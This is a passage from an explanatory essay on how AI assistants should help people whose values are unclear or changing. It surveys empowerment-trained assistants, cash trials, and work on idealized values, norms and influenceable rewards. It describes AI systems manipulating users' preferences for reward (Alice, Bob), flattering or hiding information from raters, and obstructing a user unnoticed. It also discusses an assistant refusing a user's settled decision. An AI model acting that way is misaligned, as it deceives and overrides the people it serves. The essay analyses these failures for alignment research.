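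This relates to empowerment because the uncertainty about the next word limits how much information someone's choice of that word can carry about the future. If the word is predictable, Ana loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable word isn't necessarily important. Whether she ends with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes" could be as hard to predict as whether she joins.

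An important word can also be predictable. If Ana writes the letter in a religious week, after a page about her vocation, the model might give "join" a probability of 0.95. The whole phrase would then have a probability of 0.81, above the threshold, so the assistant would write her decision for her. It would probably write the opposite in a letter to her brother the following week.

Ellis and colleagues first tested their method on 554 competition problems, with another language model as the programmer. When the programmer was Gemma, a Google model, the three assistants they trained led to correct solutions for 17 or 18 per cent of the problems, and none of the alternatives did better than about 10 per cent. When the programmer was a larger Llama model, one trained assistant reached 28.2 per cent, compared with 17.0 for its best alternative. Another reached 21.8 per cent, compared with 19.8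 for its best alternative, a difference within the margin of error.

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 192 per cent over an assistant trained to continue the programmer's text for a fixed length. The tables show a gap of about that size in one case, where the new assistant scored 28.2 per cent and the fixed-length one scored 9.7. The untrained assistant scored 17.0 per cent in that case, so the fixed-length training had made it worse, and the new assistant's improvement over the untrained one was about two thirds. The results don't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show that any of the assistants helped.

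Eighteen people then worked on one of two programming problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
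| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more, and 17 said they had to delete less of its work. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, though that could easily be chance. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether participants solved more of the problem with either assistant, so the study measures how pleasant and unobtrusive the help was.

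The threshold in this study was also much lower than in the main simulations, about 6 per cent instead of 80, because people in a pilot study had preferred that version. The assistants were also instructed to try to infer what code the human wants next. So even in this study the assistant had to guess the person's intentions, though its training limited how far it acted on that guess.

### Related results from 2026

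Stopping when unsure may be useful even if it has nothing to do with empowerment. In *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026), a code assistant leaves a placeholder where it is uncertain and writes the rest. Training on examples with placeholders worked better than training on real users' edits. The researchers improved the assistant further by rewarding it for reducing the editing a user would have to do. Its success suggests that caution may also explain much of the appeal of Ellis and colleagues' assistant.

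Goal inference has meanwhile improved. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot assistant that uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and drops those that stop fitting the evidence. Of 12 people who tried it, 11 preferred it to two other assistants and to controlling the robot alone, while the other preferred to work alone. Users complained that one of the other assistants "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Goal inference evidently still fails in the way Du and colleagues described, but a better method can avoid much of the trouble, even in open-ended tasks.

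Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, help explain why more empowerment doesn't reliably bring more success. They prove that a person who can achieve many different goals must have a certain minimum of empowerment, but that having this much empowerment doesn't guarantee she can achieve them. Suppose Ana's two taxi buttons are cross-wired, so that the convent button always takes her to the shop and the shop button always takes her to the convent. She still has 1 bit of empowerment, but if she trusts the labels, she always goes to the wrong place. An observer who knew about the wiring could then tell from her destination where she had meant to go.

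An assistant could also give her a panel of switches for a thousand lamps. This would add a thousand bits to her empowerment but wouldn't help her lead either of the lives she is considering. In simulations of small random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and the ability to achieve goals tended to rise together. But the measures they compared agreed on which situation was best only about half the time, even though the simulations excluded crossed wires and useless switches.

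### Hidden goals and unsettled goals

In all the experiments on empowerment, the person had a fixed goal. The simulated person wanted one particular square, the leader wanted an apple and the cook wanted to serve dishes. The human players had to land on the marked site, and the programmers had to pass a set of tests. The person knew the goal, while the helper knew only part of it or none of it.

Ana's situation is different even if her values are merely unclear, because she doesn't know what she wants either. If her values are indeterminate, there is no goal square yet, and if they are unstable, the square moves every week. An assistant that helps her toward whatever she is currently pursuing would help her enter the convent one week and leave it the next. The experiments can't show whether that would be good for her, because success in them means reaching the goal.

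*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer, because it deals with people who hesitate or change their minds while steering a robot arm. The robot estimates the person's goal and how confident it is in that estimate. When it is confident, it guides the person's hand towards the goal. When it isn't, it only resists movements that don't fit its estimate, so that the person can feel the disagreement. In user studies, this improved performance over ordinary goal inference. It would be a sensible way to help Ana when she hovers between two cups on a table. It is less useful for decisions about her savings, because she may feel sure every week and still reverse her decision.

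Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on a person's actual current goals partly because other researchers have argued that goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably. To test that claim, researchers would have to recruit people who had not yet decided something important, such as whether to change careers. Some participants would get an assistant that guessed what they wanted, and others would get one that kept their options open. The researchers would then have to wait for the participants to decide before comparing the assistants.

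### Money and housing with few conditions

Trials of cash and housing come closer to this, because nobody tells the recipients what to aim for. In one of the largest, the American non-profit OpenResearch recruited 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois and randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The others received $50 a month. Recipients could spend the money on anything.

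The researchers reported in 2024 that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and the quality of their jobs did not improve. Their stress and food insecurity fell considerably at first, but these benefits faded. They used more hospital care, yet their physical health did not improve, and the results were precise enough to rule out even small gains.

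Baby's First Years, another American trial, followed 1,000 low-income mothers from shortly after they gave birth. Some received $333 a month and the others $20. Mothers who received the larger amount spent more money on their children and more time on early learning with them. In brain recordings at about age one, their babies seemed to have more of the fast brain activity that researchers associate with later language and thinking skills, though the evidence was borderline. Results published in 2025 showed no significant difference between the two groups of children at age four in language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity.

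At Home/Chez Soi tested a housing programme in five Canadian cities between 2009 and 2013, with more than 2,000 homeless people who had a mental illness. Many housing programmes require people to stop drinking or accept treatment before they can have a permanent home. This one offered people a home straight away and let them decide about treatment later, although they had to accept regular visits from staff and put part of their income towards the rent. The comparison group had access to the usual services.

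Among about 1,200 people with moderate needs, those in the programme spent between 63 and 77 per cent of their days in stable housing over two years, depending on the city, compared with 24 to 39 per cent for those with the usual services. But both groups improved by similar amounts on a general measure of health-related quality of life, in symptoms of mental illness, and in problems with alcohol or drugs.

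Of the three trials, At Home/Chez Soi is closest to the deferral view, because it made people safer first and left other decisions to them. It shows that a programme can provide one of the basics to people whose lives are in serious disorder without first changing how they live. The weaker results for quality of life fit Sen's objection that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. The two cash trials also fit this objection, since money alone did not improve health or speed up children's development by age four.

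### Whose standards the trials used

These disappointing results depend partly on what the researchers chose to measure. An economist may count two fewer hours of work as a loss, but a recipient who spends those hours with her father may value them more than anything else the money made possible. A mother might use the money to move away from a violent partner, which could matter more to her than her child's vocabulary score. A trial that looked mainly at child development could easily miss that benefit.

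Some outcomes came closer to the recipients' own standards. Participants reported their own stress in the OpenResearch trial and rated their own quality of life in the Canadian trial. But the researchers still chose the questions and decided how to combine the answers, so someone who most wanted to reconcile with her daughter could have done so with little change in her score.

Spending records aren't enough to show whether help worked, since a recipient who spends more on restaurants may enjoy eating out or may just be too exhausted to cook. Researchers could instead ask people what they hope to achieve and check later whether they have done it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI assistants, which uses records of use to compare how often people achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. That would be better than counting accepted suggestions, but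 Ana's result would depend on which week researchers asked about her goal. They could ask her at the end of a trial whether she was glad of the help, but she might then be judging it by values she didn't have when the trial began.

### A helper far more capable than the person

The assistants in these experiments had far less knowledge of the world than the people they helped, or at best were good at one narrow task. A more capable assistant would avoid some of their failures. It could calculate empowerment properly instead of estimating it from the variance of simulated futures, and it could look far enough ahead to see why someone might enter a dead end. It would presumably also be much better at inferring goals, which was the faster method in Du and colleagues' grid whenever the list of possible goals was short and correct.

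Greater capability would make other failures worse. Ellis and colleagues' assistant stops only where a language model cannot easily predict the next words. As models get better at predicting Ana, the assistant would stop less often, and one that could predict her almost perfectly would write the whole letter. She would have less to decide, although her decisions would matter as much as before. A designer could tell the assistant to stop at important choices instead, but would then have to say which choices are important to Ana.

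A more capable helper could also do more harm if its aim were slightly wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper could block a corridor only by standing in it, and the players could see when the lander kept hovering. If Ana's system judged that the convent would leave her with too few options, it could obstruct her without her noticing, for example by letting an application deadline pass. The helpers in these experiments had no opportunity to mislead the person or change what she wanted. Ordinary chatbots already have some of these opportunities, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that real conversations with them carry a meaningful potential to disempower people.

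The cash trials did not test most of what the helper would do. Money cannot make plans, as an AI system can, and the researchers did not try to influence how people spent it. Recipients also controlled the payments as soon as they arrived, whereas under the deferral view an AI system would invest Ana's money and perhaps make her far richer before she decided what to do with it. The payments were modest, so the trials provide little evidence about people who control great wealth or influence. They also can't show what happens when everyone has a powerful helper. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) warns that one person's gain may be another's loss.

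The helpers in the Canadian trial were people, and their regular visits were part of the programme. They could find a participant a flat and remind him of an appointment, but he could argue with them, avoid them or complain to their manager. He understood roughly what they could do and could usually tell when they were pressuring him. Ana might not be able to tell if her helper were a system much better than she was at planning and persuasion, even if it gave her a home and an income as reliably as the human helpers did.

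## Whether there is anything settled for the person to find out

On the deferral view, a helper protects Ana and her savings until she has worked out what she wants. If her values are indeterminate, there is nothing yet to work out, so it is less obvious what she would be waiting for.

One possible reply is that what Ana would prefer on reflection already settles the matter, even though she hasn't reflected yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once treated something like this as his best guess about the nature of value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why he came to doubt it. On the view he examines, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. So the convent would be right for Ana because her idealized self would approve of it, not the other way around.

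### A self whose favourite world makes no sense

Most versions of this view give the idealized person full information. Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody could hold that much information without becoming something very strange, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but admits that it probably isn't conscious.

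Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and galaxy Joe, an enhanced version of himself, warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he would also agree with a brainwasher once the brainwashing had worked. So he needs a way to tell whether the enhancement revealed something precious or turned him into an alien.

It would be easy to find out what a robot valued if its goal were written in one part of its program. We could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal stayed the same, but we could also just read the goal without idealizing the robot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such separately written goal, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits, so someone has to choose a procedure for turning these into a set of values.

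Learning the facts would correct someone who loves a robot dog because he thinks it is conscious. But Ana could know every fact about both lives and still not know how to weigh her family against her vocation. The order in which she learned the facts might also affect her answer, so giving people the facts may not be a neutral procedure. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would regard it as brainwashing before reading it and as enlightening afterward.

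Ana could choose the procedure herself, using the attitudes she has now. But she may be as divided about this as about everything else, trusting prayer one week and her accountant the next. Carlsmith compares the problem to telling people who disagree about voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure. Letting an idealized Ana choose would be circular, and it would rule out very little, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing.

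Carlsmith concludes that no idealized self has automatic authority over the actual person. People can consult imagined wiser selves as advisers, but they have to decide which to trust, and that decision partly creates who they are. He admits he can't fully explain how such a choice avoids being arbitrary. His partial answer is that it doesn't feel like picking between two identical things, because the person still cares which way it goes.

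None of this proves that reasonable procedures would lead Ana to different conclusions. Carlsmith allows that they might converge, and he expects at least partial agreement, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats. Partial agreement is enough for much of "the basics" in the deferral view, but not for deciding what Ana's savings are for.

### Small steps, each endorsed by the last

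In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't work as a definition of goodness. But he considers it a useful guide for people who are too busy competing or preventing disasters to work out what is good. They can take "baby steps" instead of picking a galaxy-sized adviser, with the person at each step endorsing the next, much as each day's Ana picks her successor in the procedure he described with Cotra and Xu. Carlsmith thought this version was reasonable to defer to.

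Christiano also said that the simplest version of the idea soon loses its value. Once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, they face hard questions about which idealizations are best. He added that even the apparently simple steps are value-laden, because a human being isn't a single coherent entity and different ways of improving someone's situation could favour different sides of her.

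Suppose Ana feels most drawn to the convent late at night, when she is tired and alone, and most drawn to the shop after a good breakfast. A system that makes sure she is rested before she thinks about her future gives what most people would call ordinary care, but it also makes her more likely to choose the shop. She might approve of this rule in the morning and resent it at night.

The chain of future Anas can therefore end in more than one way. If she spends next week on retreat, each later Ana may endorse the one before until the last is a contented nun. If she spends it in the shop, an equally well-endorsed chain may end with a contented shop owner. Investing her money would still be worth 90 units to either of them, so the advice to invest still holds. But the probability that she becomes a nun no longer reflects only the system's ignorance, because it depends partly on which week the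 system arranges.

### When waiting stops paying

Whether Ana should wait depends on which condition she is in. If her values are unclear and a year of enquiry would reveal them, waiting gains her 40 units on average, as in the earlier calculation. The system should keep both lives open to her and help her gather evidence, such as by finding former nuns and shop owners for her to question.

If her values are indeterminate, she may come to value whichever life she enters. If this happens 80 per cent of the time and the money does no good otherwise, committing today is worth 80 units, whichever life she picks. Waiting a year is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, because the delay again reduces the benefit from 100 units to 90 and she learns nothing by waiting.

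The system may not know whether her values are unclear or indeterminate. Let r be the probability that they are unclear. Waiting gains 40 units if they are unclear and loses 8 if they are indeterminate, so it is better on average when 40r is greater than 8(1 − r), or when r is above about 17 per cent. Suppose r starts at 50 per cent, so the system waits, and it expects a year of enquiry to settle unclear values 19 times in 20. If the year settles nothing, r falls to about 5 per cent, and the system should then encourage her to choose.

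This works only if the enquiry doesn't create the values it is meant to reveal. If a month in the convent would give Ana a vocation, booking the retreat practically makes the decision. A system that could predict this should tell her, so that she knows she is choosing a life and not testing one. (If her values are unstable, certainty after a retreat would mean little, and she might do better to agree on a rule for deciding that she accepts in both kinds of week.)

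Commitment closes off options, which can be part of its value. If the system secretly kept 50,000 dollars aside in case Ana left the order, she wouldn't really have taken a vow of poverty. Supporters of deferral can answer that their system would hand over everything once she decided. But waiting makes the decision harder. If her savings grew by 7 per cent a year, a vow that costs her 200,000 dollars today would cost about 393,000 in ten years.

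*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes another danger of waiting. It uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, which is facing a life-changing and often irreversible choice and making it your own, and *drifting*, which is entering a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that someone can have plenty of options and still lack the ability to opt, and that AI systems can weaken this ability while appearing to support it. If Ana's system renews her investments every January and she never decides, she could drift into being a wealthy laywoman while both options remain formally open.

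Ji grants that a life someone drifts into may turn out well, and the argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often AI causes drift. Two of the paper's recommendations would change what Ana's system does. The system should be honest with her that it can't use probabilities to show what being a nun will come to mean to her. If a path it guided her onto fails, it should also help repair what she lost by taking it. For instance, if she left the order, it could help her find work and a home without having kept a secret fund.

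### Working towards a value one does not yet have

Carlsmith's talk of creating oneself can suggest a single act of will. In an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a slower process, which she calls *aspiration*. Her example is a student who takes a music class in order to become a lover of classical music. The student can't just decide to value it, because she doesn't yet grasp what is good about it. But she works hard to change, so the change doesn't just happen to her either. Callard thinks this work is more like learning than deciding.

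She says an aspirant acts for a *proleptic reason*, which has two sides. One appeals to the person the aspirant is now, such as the student's wish for a good grade, and the other points to the person she is trying to become. The student is a little embarrassed that grades matter to her. Similarly, Ana might go to morning prayers because she likes the singing, while hoping to be moved one day by whatever moves the nuns.

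Callard contrasts aspiration with *ambition*, in which people already know what they will gain from success. Ambition fits the deferral view well, because someone who knows why she wants a million dollars mainly needs help getting it. In Callard's view, an aspirant has to reach for something specific, so a young woman who travels around Europe to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she has a more specific goal. If that is right, Ana won't acquire a vocation by staying safe, solvent and open-minded. She has to start living in a somewhat religious way before she fully understands why she would want to.

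Callard also discusses people who see their situation from two ethical points of view and can't add up the reasons from both. She thinks they resolve the conflict through aspiration. Ana's weekly reversals could come from this kind of conflict. If so, another list of pros and cons wouldn't end them, but practice might.

Aspirants need a lot of help with this. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes a passage from *Aspiration* in which Callard calls them "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own ideas of value are insufficient. She thinks teachers should provide an environment where students are likely to find what they can't yet describe, without planting their own preferences in students or treating students as customers who know what they came for.

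For Ana, such help might mean finding a nun who will talk to her every week, waking her for prayers when she would rather sleep, and telling her when she seems to be going only for the singing. The system would need to know what progress in a religious life looks like, which supports the values-first view. But it wouldn't need to know whether she will take her vows, and it could help her learn the family trade in the same way.

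Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors and having a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier and he noticed new things to enjoy, such as control over his own fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they grew stronger. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect. Neither objection makes much difference to a helper, who can still start from what Ana already likes about the convent.

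More importantly here, Katsafanas also notes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to learn from. Ana can watch nuns and shop owners, but Carlsmith can't meet anyone who loves galaxy Joe's machines. Aspiration may therefore explain how people grow into lives that others already lead, but be much less useful for understanding futures that nobody has experienced.

Callard also believes that people can aspire only to things that really are valuable, because nobody can learn what isn't true. If she is right, Ana can still find out whether a religious life is worth living, even though no fact about her present preferences settles it. Carlsmith sets aside the possibility of any such independent truth. This difference affects how far a helper can go wrong, because on Callard's account a system could faithfully support every step Ana takes towards something worthless.

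Aspiration also reduces the conflict between commitment and keeping options open. In a review also called *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that Callard sees the dramatic moment of decision as one part of a longer transformation. Catholic orders allow for this, since a newcomer usually spends years as a novice and under temporary vows before making permanent ones. Ana's system could look after her savings during those years and release them at the end. It couldn't do the same for her brother if his landlord wanted an answer about the lease by Friday.

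### Norms for the role of assistant

If Ana's preferences don't settle what the system should do, it could follow norms instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road, and that the people affected negotiate these norms.

Their argument starts from the different ways preferences change. When someone learns new facts, a helper can reasonably follow the better-informed preference. But people also change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. A helper that serves whatever the person wants at the moment risks manipulating her. If it combines her past, present and future preferences, it has to decide how much each should count.

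Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that a good assistant would admit its uncertainty about the person's values and would not assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. If she faced a hard choice between options that might not be comparable, it would help her make an informed decision without claiming to know which was best. It would let her values develop in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them, and it would refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

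They think developers already do something like this. The people who rate a language model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it satisfies their own wishes. So the ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants, although researchers usually call them preferences.

Norms of this kind could supply much of what "safe and resourced" leaves out. In the case of the unconscious Jehovah's Witness, doctors in many countries have to respect a valid written refusal of treatment, and rules set out what makes a refusal valid and who decides if there is doubt. A doctor can apply these rules without a theory of what the patient ultimately values. Trustees have similar rules about how much risk they may take with someone else's money. The rules still reflect values, but nobody has to work out the patient's or beneficiary's own values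 to follow them.

This doesn't replace the aim of keeping people safe and resourced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Du and colleagues in saying that a good assistant "empowers" people to choose, and they add that it still has to learn each user's preferences. An assistant also can't stay completely neutral about Ana's choice, because her 200,000 dollars have to be somewhere while she thinks. A norm can specify where the system should keep them, but whoever wrote it had to weigh lives like the nun's and the shop owner's.

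People may also struggle to agree on the norms. Ana's brother and the order would probably want different rules about large gifts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could follow norms people *would* agree on, which avoids a lot of actual bargaining. But what people would agree on depends on how we imagine the negotiation, so we again face Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure. He observes that people who can't agree on a voting method may still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. Hypothetical agreement could therefore rule out the worst assistants without settling what a good one should do with Ana's savings.

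Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are content for people to use different assistants when those assistants have little effect on outsiders. The order might offer one that encourages generosity, and a bank might offer one that encourages thrift. Ana would then have to choose between them, and her choice would probably change from week to week.

Later work in this tradition again depends partly on what people value. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also bases AI norms on agreement, but assumes that the agreement should maximize mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. If a person's values are indeterminate, some of the preferences to be measured don't exist, and measuring her welfare instead requires a view about what makes her life go well.

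Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, accept that designers need a more substantive account of values. They argue, as Carlsmith does, that correcting someone's preferences depends on outside judgements, such as what counts as full information. They also criticise norms written as ordinary text, because vague principles fail in new situations and developers have to keep patching them. They propose *thick models of value*, structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wishes and can record why a person cares about something. In one example, a user asks about health and the assistant works out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. This would help a system looking after Marta in the Alps.

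Edelman and colleagues, who include Heitzig, say the approach is still mostly theoretical. They also want these models to distinguish changes of value that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. For Ana, that test may give no single answer, since she might endorse whichever life she had tried.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) says role-appropriate standards may sometimes override people's preferences to better support their relationships, institutions and wants. An assistant with such standards might refuse to transfer Ana's savings on the first Sunday she asks, as a careful lawyer might insist on a cooling-off period. If it still refused after she had lived as a novice for five years, it would be putting its own standard in place of the decision the deferral view leaves to her.

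## Values that change because of the help

An AI system that defers to a person's decision still has to know which decision counts, because people change their minds. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later, and tells her that if he does ask, she should regard him as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he changes his mind and asks her to let him revoke the document.

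Parfit suggests that the wife could plausibly feel that her promise was to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from it. Suppose the nobleman had relied on an AI system instead. On the deferral view, the system should protect his land until he decides what it is for, but he has made two opposite decisions. It could side with the young man because he foresaw the change and took precautions, or with the older man because he has more experience and will have to live without the land.

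Waiting tends to favour the older man. If the young man had signed nothing and the system had looked after his estates, it would have handed them to the man he was at forty-five. By then he would have lived for twenty years as a rich landowner, which might well be why he stopped being a socialist. Ana faces a similar risk. If she watches her savings grow for ten years, poverty may come to seem foolish to her, even if nobody argues against it.

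The later self isn't always more experienced or calmer than the earlier one. Suppose Daniel stopped using heroin three months ago and has asked his AI system to give him only enough money for food and rent. On a bad night he asks for 2,000 dollars. He has lost much of his tolerance, so a dose he once survived could now kill him. Money can contribute to such harm. Carlos Dobkin and Steven Puller (2007) found that drug-related hospital admissions in California rose by 23 per cent in the first five days of the month, and linked much of the rise to people receiving disability payments. This doesn't mean cash is dangerous for most people. David Evans and Anna Popova's review of studies of cash transfers in poorer countries found that recipients generally did not spend more on alcohol and tobacco.

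Most people would probably side with Daniel's earlier self, who set the limit, and would be much less sure about the nobleman. In both cases an earlier self tries to restrain a later one, so the order of events can't explain the difference. One explanation is that Daniel may wish he didn't want the drug even on the bad night, whereas the nobleman is content with his new opinions. But to act on this distinction, a system would have to know how people feel about their own desires, which is already a large part of knowing what they value.

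### When the helper causes the change

As far as Parfit tells us, the nobleman's wife had no part in his change of heart. An AI system might cause such a change, and might even score better by doing so. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

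Standard models of an AI's decisions use a single reward function, so they can't describe what happened to Alice. Carroll and colleagues use a separate reward function, R_θ, for each *cognitive state* θ that a person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model also contains the probability

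T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that the world moves from state s to state s′, and the person from cognitive state θ to θ′, when the system takes action a. The system can therefore change the person who judges its work as well as the work itself. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he believes them at the next step, and if it doesn't, he is his ordinary self at the next step. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to each step without conspiracy theories and −100 to each step with them. Once he believes them, he gives −100 to each step without them and 100 to each step with them. Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the system runs for five steps, one a day.

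| Who awards the points | The system never shows them | The system always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob the believer, throughout | −500 | 500 |

The 300 is the sum of −100 for the first day, when Bob still objects, and 100 for each of the other four days. If the system ran for only two days, showing him the theories would earn 0 points by this standard and leaving him alone would earn 20. Converting him scores higher if the system runs for at least three days. By the values Bob has at the end, converting him scores higher even if the system runs for one day, because the converted Bob gives 100 points to his own conversion.

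If ordinary Bob chose a much larger negative number to reflect how much he hates the idea, the believer could raise his numbers too, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's case in a second example, in which Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates being nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she doesn't want it to at the time. Many people would say that the trainer should do it, though others would find this paternalistic. Leaving Bob alone, by contrast, may seem obviously right. But a rule based only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't be right about both if influence is wrong for Bob and right for Diana. Ana's brother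 might say that a month in the convent would do to her what the conspiracy theories do to Bob, while her confessor would compare it to Diana's exercise.

### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a system could use when a person's preferences change.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
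| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change is acceptable if they approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may stop them from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | It can't help them develop better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the system leaves their development unchanged | Often almost nothing is permitted |
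| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The system is less capable and can still influence them |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Developers already use methods that resemble some of these standards. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can score well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

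Real-time reward becomes more dangerous as a system plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified, predictable world in which a person can change once and can't change back. In that world, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it can get a higher average reward afterward than it could without the change. Suppose that talking Ana out of the convent would lose the system 100 points because of her distress, but then earn it one extra point a week because she would be easier to satisfy. The system would gain from doing it if it planned more than 100 weeks ahead. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem, because some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and reduces the reader's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account.

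Using the person's initial judgement can also go wrong, though it seems safer. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he was living as a poet, he would hate it. A system that used his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then give every step −10 points. With other users, it would prevent change instead. Asking people again later might not help, because once Bob believed the conspiracy theories, he would ask for more of them.

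A helper can also influence someone's values without trying to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the Overcooked kitchen game in which cooks come to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who likes delivering onions can earn slightly more reward than one who prefers plates. A helper that used real-time reward could block the plates until the cook gave up and learned to like onions. A helper that used the cook's initial preferences could keep a cook who prefers plates away from the onions in case she came to like them. Ana's system could similarly influence her values by filling her diary with retreats or with shifts in the shop.

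Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is unambiguous desirability, which lets the system follow a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making things worse for another. Renewing Ana's health insurance would pass, as long as neither the nun nor the shop owner objected to the cost. But ordinary Bob and tired Diana each veto any interference, so the system would have to leave both alone.

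This standard also requires defining what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard. If the system leaves Ana's money in an account where it grows, she gets used to being rich. If it leaves the money in cash, inflation slowly makes her poorer. Either outcome may affect what she comes to want.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between systems that do very little and systems that rely on contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends, pupils and patients in ways most of us accept, without a general theory of changing selves. For Ana, this supports a modest version of the values-first view, in which her system needs some idea of which ways of changing her mind are legitimate but doesn't need to know which life she will choose.

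### Keeping the judge out of the system's reach

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's plan is vulnerable to the problem with final reward, because the last person in their chain of trusted successors rates what the system does today. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they recognize that manipulating people into being happy with the result might be much easier than gaining resources for them in a competitive economy.

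Suppose Ana's system can either invest her savings carefully or lose them in reckless trades and then spend the year convincing her that she is better off without money. Ana would rate the outcome at 90 after the careful plan and at 95 after the reckless one. If each plan is judged by the values Ana would hold after it, the system should choose the reckless plan.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to separate the person who judges a possible world from the people who live in it. The Ana in the careful world would ask the system what it predicts about the reckless world, learn that the money was gone, and perhaps rate that world at 10. The system would gain nothing from spending a year persuading the Ana in the reckless world, because her rating wouldn't count.

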